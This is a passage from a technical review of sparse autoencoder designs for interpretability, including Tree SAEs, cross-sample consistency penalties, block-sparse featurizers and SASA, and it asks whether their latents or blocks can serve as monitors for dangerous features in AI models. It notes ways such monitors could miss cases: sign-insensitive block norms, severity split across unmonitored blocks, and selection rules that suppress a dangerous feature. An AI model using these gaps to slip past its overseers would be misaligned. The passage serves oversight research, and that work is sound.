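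The nested losses in Matryoshka SAEs protect general latents, but no single latent can encode a position on a ring. The smallest dictionary might learn a latent for "a day of the week", and the larger ones could then tile the ring as before. Bhalla and colleagues observed dilution in Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries, including Matryoshka SAEs.

### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents in layers and can assign each one a parent in a lower layer. A latent with a parent can fire only when the parent fires. If the latent for "short" is a child of the one for "starts with S", then the "starts with S" latent must fire whenever the "short" latent does. Training also requires each layer and those below it to reconstruct the activation together, much as in the Matryoshka design. Latents that haven't fired for more than 10 million tokens are periodically moved to parents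 with a large accumulated error.

Cao and colleagues found that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. In one pair, the supposed parent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and the supposed child responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was weakly active on the political words, so the pair passed the usual test. Cao and colleagues therefore also check that both decoder directions point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe.

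On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. They also had many more dead latents than Matryoshka SAEs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree structure.

Children of the same parent fired together in less than 3 percent of cases. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the children represent different aspects of the parent, but latents that each cover a different part of a ring would also rarely fire together. A tree could place seven weekday latents under one "weekday" parent. An overseer could then watch the parent for any mention of a weekday and would already know which latents belong together, but the day itself would still be split over seven latents. A child can fire only when its parent's value is above zero, but that value may be small, so an alarm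 with a higher threshold on the parent could still miss some days.

### Consistency across a batch

L1 and TopK judge each input separately, so they don't penalise a dictionary for representing a feature with one latent on some inputs and another latent on others. C²R, or cross-sample consistency regularisation, adds a penalty that compares inputs. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

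$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\big)$$

to the loss. Here $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s values over the batch, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

Suppose a batch contains 100 cases of one feature, all with strength 1. If one latent handles all of them, its list of activations has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents take 50 cases each, their lists each have length 7.1, for a total of 14.1. An L1 penalty would be 100 either way. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ limits the penalty to latents that point in similar directions. Without it, reconstruction became much worse, presumably because the penalty then also applied to unrelated features.

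| Training method | Absorption score | How well the model's output survives reconstruction (1 is perfect) | Average cosine with the most similar latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.19 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.10 |

C²R therefore removes about two thirds of the absorption at no cost in reconstruction, while Matryoshka removes more at a slight cost. Jin and colleagues also prove that the penalty pushes absorption down whenever the absorbed share of the general feature exceeds

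$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

Here $A$ is the summed squared strength of the general feature on inputs without the specific feature, and $B$ is the summed squared strength of the specific feature's own component. Of 4,555 pairs of absorbing latents, 88 percent met this condition. The median of $A/B$ was about 82, which gives a limit of 0.10, so the penalty can leave a small amount of absorption even in a typical pair.

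C²R's effect on a curved variable is hard to predict. Twelve latents spaced evenly around a ring have a cosine of 0.87 with their neighbours, so the penalty applies at three quarters of its full strength. The latents can't all merge, because one direction can't reconstruct a ring, but the penalty could push them apart. Four latents at right angles would avoid it completely, so C²R might encourage compact capture. But if half of each direction's squared length is specific to one tile, such as the word "Monday", the cosine falls to 0.43 and the penalty to less than a fifth of full strength. Jin and colleagues didn't test curved variables. If C²R leaves a ring tiled, the lower similarity between latents could make the tiles harder to regroup by direction.

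Some absorption may disappear without a new training method, since Peng and colleagues found that general latents can recover in larger ordinary SAEs. But their theory excludes tiled manifolds, so it gives no reason to expect larger SAEs to keep a ring whole.

### Charging for blocks instead of latents

For a continuous variable, a dictionary has to record whether the variable is present and what value it has. Only its presence needs to be sparse. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply this idea, known as block sparsity, to the activations of neural networks. Each block $g$ has $b$ decoder directions, the columns of $D_g$, and a list $z_g$ of $b$ coordinates. The ideal code minimises

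$$\tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks})$$

Once a block is active, its coordinates can take any values, including negative ones, at no further cost.

Fel and colleagues derive this objective from a simple model of activations. Each block is usually inactive. When it is active, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere within a ball. The activation is the sum of the active blocks' contributions plus normally distributed noise. Under this model, the most probable code for an activation minimises the expression above, and $\lambda$ is higher if the noise is larger or the blocks are active less often.

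Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large dictionary, so trained versions choose blocks by their norm, $\|z_g\|$. Take a two-dimensional block for the ring of weekdays, again with Monday at 0 degrees and Wednesday at 103. An activation contains Wednesday with a strength of 2, along with other features:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with the block's two directions and gets $(-0.45, 1.95)$.
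2. The norm of these coordinates is 2.0. Suppose three other blocks have norms of 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the dictionary keeps two blocks. It keeps the weekday block and the block with a norm of 1.1.
3. The decoder multiplies the block's directions by $-0.45$ and $1.95$ and adds the results, which returns the original point on the ring.
4. An overseer reads the norm as the strength of the weekday feature. The angle of the coordinates is 103 degrees, which is Wednesday.

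For Thursday, the same block would be active with coordinates $(-1.80, 0.87)$. An ordinary SAE with one latent along each direction would set negative coordinates to zero, so it would put Wednesday at 90 degrees, a quarter of a day too early. It would need two more latents to represent the negative halves of the axes.

Selection by norm also removes the incentive to add directions. In the earlier circle example, the L1 penalty was larger for points off the axes. A block's norm is 1 for every point on the circle, whichever axes the block uses. If we replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on the block's norm and keep $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.095 at every point. Single latents approach this loss across the whole circle as their number grows, but no finite number reaches it.

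### Block-sparse featurizers on known shapes

Fel and colleagues train three versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The Vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms. The Grassmannian version selects blocks the same way, but the directions within each block must be perpendicular, and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions with one learned scaling factor. The Group Lasso version penalises the sum of the norms and shrinks every block towards zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would multiply the Wednesday coordinates by 0.75, keeping their angle, and switch off any block with a norm below 0.5.

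They first tested the three featurizers on sums of known shapes, including lines, circles, spheres and tori. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's contribution that block reconstructed. The average $R^2$ was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three featurizers, about 0.53 for a TopK SAE, and 0.99 for an ideal reference.

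The TopK score is low partly because the test compares single units. One straight direction can't reconstruct a circle, even if the SAE's other latents cover the rest of it. A fairer comparison would regroup the SAE's latents first. Jerpelea and Ananthram did this in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (August 2026). Their data contained 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four shapes present at a time. They compared the Grassmannian version with an SAE with the same number of parameters, once on shapes that occurred independently and once on shapes that tended to occur together.

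| Method | Average $R^2$, independent shapes | Average $R^2$, correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents regrouped with a PCA of their values | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovers much of the difference when the shapes occur independently, but less when they occur together. Training with blocks did not have this problem in the test, which matters for an overseer whose examples of dangerous topics often occur together.

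### Other dictionaries for curved features

A mixture of factor analysers also represents activations with low-dimensional regions, but it assumes that each activation comes from only one of them. If a text mentions both a weekday and a temperature, the mixture returns a weighted average of the two regions' reconstructions. With equal weights and perpendicular regions, it would return about half of the weekday and half of the temperature. The mixture scored 0.38 in Fel and colleagues' synthetic test, and adding up the regions' contributions instead raised the score to 0.88.

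SMixAE, another design with multidimensional units, scored 0.71. Its score rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and selected blocks by norm. This improvement is good evidence for the principle of block sparsity, although the test data match its assumptions exactly.

Bilinear autoencoders use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation. On a ring centred on the origin, $x^2 + y^2$ has the same value everywhere, so one such latent can detect the whole ring. Its value doesn't give the position on the ring, so an overseer would have to read that in some other way.

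### Curves and lighting in image models

Fel and colleagues then trained featurizers on real image models. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, contains "curve detectors", neurons that each respond to curves within a limited range of orientations. SAE latents fill most of the gaps between those ranges, but each latent still covers only part of the full range. A single Grassmannian block responded to curves at every orientation and reconstructed them as one connected shape.

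This block had 16 dimensions, many more than a ring needs, and sweeping artificial curves through 360 degrees showed how it used them. A component that goes round once as the curve turns through a full circle accounted for about 59 percent of the variance. Components that go round two and three times accounted for another 18 and 12 percent. Each component occupies a plane, so the three together take six dimensions to capture 89 percent of the variance, although the orientation is a single number. A two-dimensional block would leave about 41 percent for other blocks to represent.

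In DINOv3, a more recent image model, they looked for blocks that follow the lighting of a scene. They rendered twelve objects while moving an artificial sun and found one block that tracked the amount of sunlight and another that tracked shadows, whatever the object was. The norm of the first block rose and fell with the measured brightness. This is the closest these experiments come to a severity scale, but it complicates the rule that the norm shows whether a variable is present and the position shows its value. If brightness determines the norm, a low norm could mean either that the scene is dim or that there is no information about light.

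### Variables that still split across blocks

Blocks reduce fragmentation but don't eliminate it. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers with different seeds, some shapes needed two blocks to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8, and some didn't reach it even with eight. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always fitted in one block. The other shapes varied from seed to seed, and every shape fitted in one block in at least one run, so the geometry alone can't explain the splits.

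Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't help, even though 128 gave exactly one block per shape. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. With eight active blocks for four shapes, every shape split. This is a serious problem for language models because the number of features varies from token to token, so no fixed number of active blocks can match it.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 pairs of blocks that had split a shape between them. Both blocks began to specialise in the shape at about the same time, and their subspaces became more similar for a while. Then the subspaces moved apart until they were almost perpendicular, with each block representing variation that the other missed. The researchers suggest that each block learns mainly from the samples it fires on, which reinforces the differences. They say they don't fully understand why this happens.

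Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from largest norm to smallest. It skips any block whose subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with that of an already accepted block, and records a win for the accepted block. Two blocks that share a shape can no longer fire together, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole shape alone. Their subspaces become more similar, and once the overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins keeps the shape permanently. On correlated shapes, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent.

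The rule could cause problems in a real model, where superposition makes unrelated features overlap. If a dangerous feature overlaps slightly with a stronger harmless one, the tournament could exclude the dangerous feature's block when both are present. Jerpelea and Ananthram report the rule's benefit only for synthetic data. They trained ordinary block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, and found that most features were still spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on the model.

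### Subspace-Aware SAEs in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language, where features may be hierarchical or change over time. Dalili and Mahdavi have nevertheless applied a similar design to GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B. Their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) keeps the groups with the largest norms. It also penalizes the sum of the singular values of the map from a group's input to its output. These values measure how strongly the map passes on each direction, so the penalty can shrink directions the group doesn't need.

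The researchers compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2, training each design three times. Every dictionary had 24,576 decoder directions, with about 120 active on each token. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six and kept 20 groups per token.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-family absorption (lower is better) | 46.4% (Matryoshka) | 23.9% |
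| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 68.9% (BatchTopK) | 86.2% |
| Reconstruction score | 99.7% (BatchTopK) | 98.7% |
| Label score | 88.4% (Matryoshka) | 83.2% |

The absorption test covers ten families, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. It measures how much of a family's representation comes from units other than the main ones. SASA has an advantage because a whole group counts as one unit, and a group's six directions can contain more of a family than one latent can. With only two directions per group, SASA's score rose to 43.4 percent, close to Matryoshka's 46.4. First-letter absorption, measured on individual coordinates, rose only from 11.3 to 13.9 percent. The size of the unit therefore probably explains much of the improvement on families but not most of the improvement on letters.

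To test member prediction, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the units that best detected a family, such as weekdays, and trained a classifier to tell from those units which member the text mentioned. SASA could use one group of six directions, and the other dictionaries up to six latents. Suppose an ordinary SAE has one latent for each month. Six latents can identify six months, and the classifier has to guess among the rest, so its accuracy is about 58 percent if the months are equally common. Two directions, however, are enough to place all twelve months on a ring. The test therefore measures what can be learned from a few units, and the information the other SAEs seem to lack may still be present in latents outside the chosen six.

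The reconstruction score compares the model's prediction loss with its loss when the activations are set to zero. SASA scores 98.7 percent, a shortfall of 1.3 percent, which is more than three times the others' 0.3 or 0.4 percent. An overseer might reasonably accept this for a monitor that runs alongside the model, as long as the missing part doesn't contain the dangerous features.

Label scores fell because one description has to cover everything that activates a group. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region of the group's six dimensions. The label "expressions of time" would describe when the group is active but not how its coordinates distinguish a month from a season. The usual test measures only how well a label predicts whether the group is active, so a label that also described the regions would not score higher.

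In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found eight SASA groups selective for month names, compared with 77 latents in a published SAE. Two of the groups dominated the ring and supplied 67 percent of the activity, while the SAE's twelve dominant latents supplied 28 percent. SASA scatters the variable much less than the SAE does, but still splits it across several groups. Each group has up to eight directions, so the eight groups may contain as many as 64 directions, not far below the SAE's 77 latents.

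The researchers also tested whether Mistral depends on these groups. In prompts where the model gave month names a total probability of 86 percent, removing the activation's component in the chosen group's subspace lowered this to 41 percent. Removing the components of comparison groups left it at about 85 percent or more. For weekdays, removing the chosen group's component lowered the probability from 90 to 45 percent. Removing one group has a large effect, but the model can still often produce the right kind of word without it.

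### A recovery theorem for one feature

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under simple conditions, SASA's objective favours keeping a feature in one group. The theorem covers a single feature whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace. It assumes that each group has at least $d$ directions, that only one group may be active, and that the weight of the singular-value penalty lies between 0 and $t^2/d$. Under these assumptions, every optimal solution sends almost all the activations to the same group, and that group's output spans exactly the feature's subspace.

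The penalty explains why. Two groups could each reconstruct part of a circle, but each would need two dimensions, so the penalty would count two dimensions twice. With a radius of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best single group has a total loss of 0.19, while two groups that each reconstruct two opposite quarters of the circle have a loss of at least 0.33. Adding a group raises the loss here, unlike under an L1 penalty, where adding a direction lowers it.

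The theorem stops at one feature because real activations contain many. With several features present, each group's norm also includes interference from the others, so the encoder may select the wrong groups. A known result guarantees correct selection for a slower, step-by-step procedure if the number of active groups $s$ satisfies

$$s < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between directions in two different groups. With 20 active groups, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.026. But 4,096 groups of six perpendicular directions can't fit into GPT-2's 768 dimensions without some pair of groups having a cosine of at least 0.035. The guarantee therefore can't apply to a dictionary of this size, although the selection may still work in practice. SASA also selects its groups in a single pass, which the result doesn't cover. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the case of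 several features to future work.

### How large should a block be?

If a block is too small, the variable has to be split across several blocks, and if it is too large, other features can occupy the spare dimensions. We can't choose the block size by reconstruction quality, since that keeps improving as blocks grow.

Fel and colleagues instead measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because identifying the active blocks takes fewer bits than identifying each active latent. Identifying 64 active latents out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits, while identifying 16 active four-latent blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164. But larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates. For DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used only about three.

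That average is a poor guide to any particular variable. The InceptionV1 curves need six dimensions for 89 percent of their variance, and the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six for 95 percent. A dictionary with three-dimensional blocks would split both. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found up to three separate linear features sharing one three-dimensional block.

The reported attempts to solve this with a mixture of block sizes failed. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so most of the selected blocks were large, and even line segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured one-dimensional blocks instead. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time, so training left it there. SASA's penalty helps only partly. On synthetic data, it reduced the effective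 size of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which still leaves room for other features.

Sharing a block matters for alarms because the block's norm measures only distance from the origin. If a block contains one dangerous feature and two harmless ones, an alarm on its norm fires on all three. The norm also doesn't depend on sign, so requests to build a weapon and requests to dismantle one produce the same score if they lie in opposite directions within a block. The overseer would have to use the block's coordinates to separate them.

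### Are blocks ready for use as alarms?

None of these studies reports using a block to detect harmful requests or deception. The closest result is for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where Fel and colleagues chose the single block that best detected each class. These blocks had higher F1 scores than the best single SAE latents at every budget tested, and the advantage grew with block size. But the images and classes were balanced and familiar, while a safety monitor has to find rare cases that may differ from its examples.

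A test of blocks on a safety problem could use requests on one subject that vary in severity. It should compare three detectors at the same false-alarm rate: the position within the best block, the best group of ordinary latents, and a linear probe on the original activations. It should also report recall at each severity level, because if severity is split between two blocks, the most severe requests could fall in the unmonitored one.
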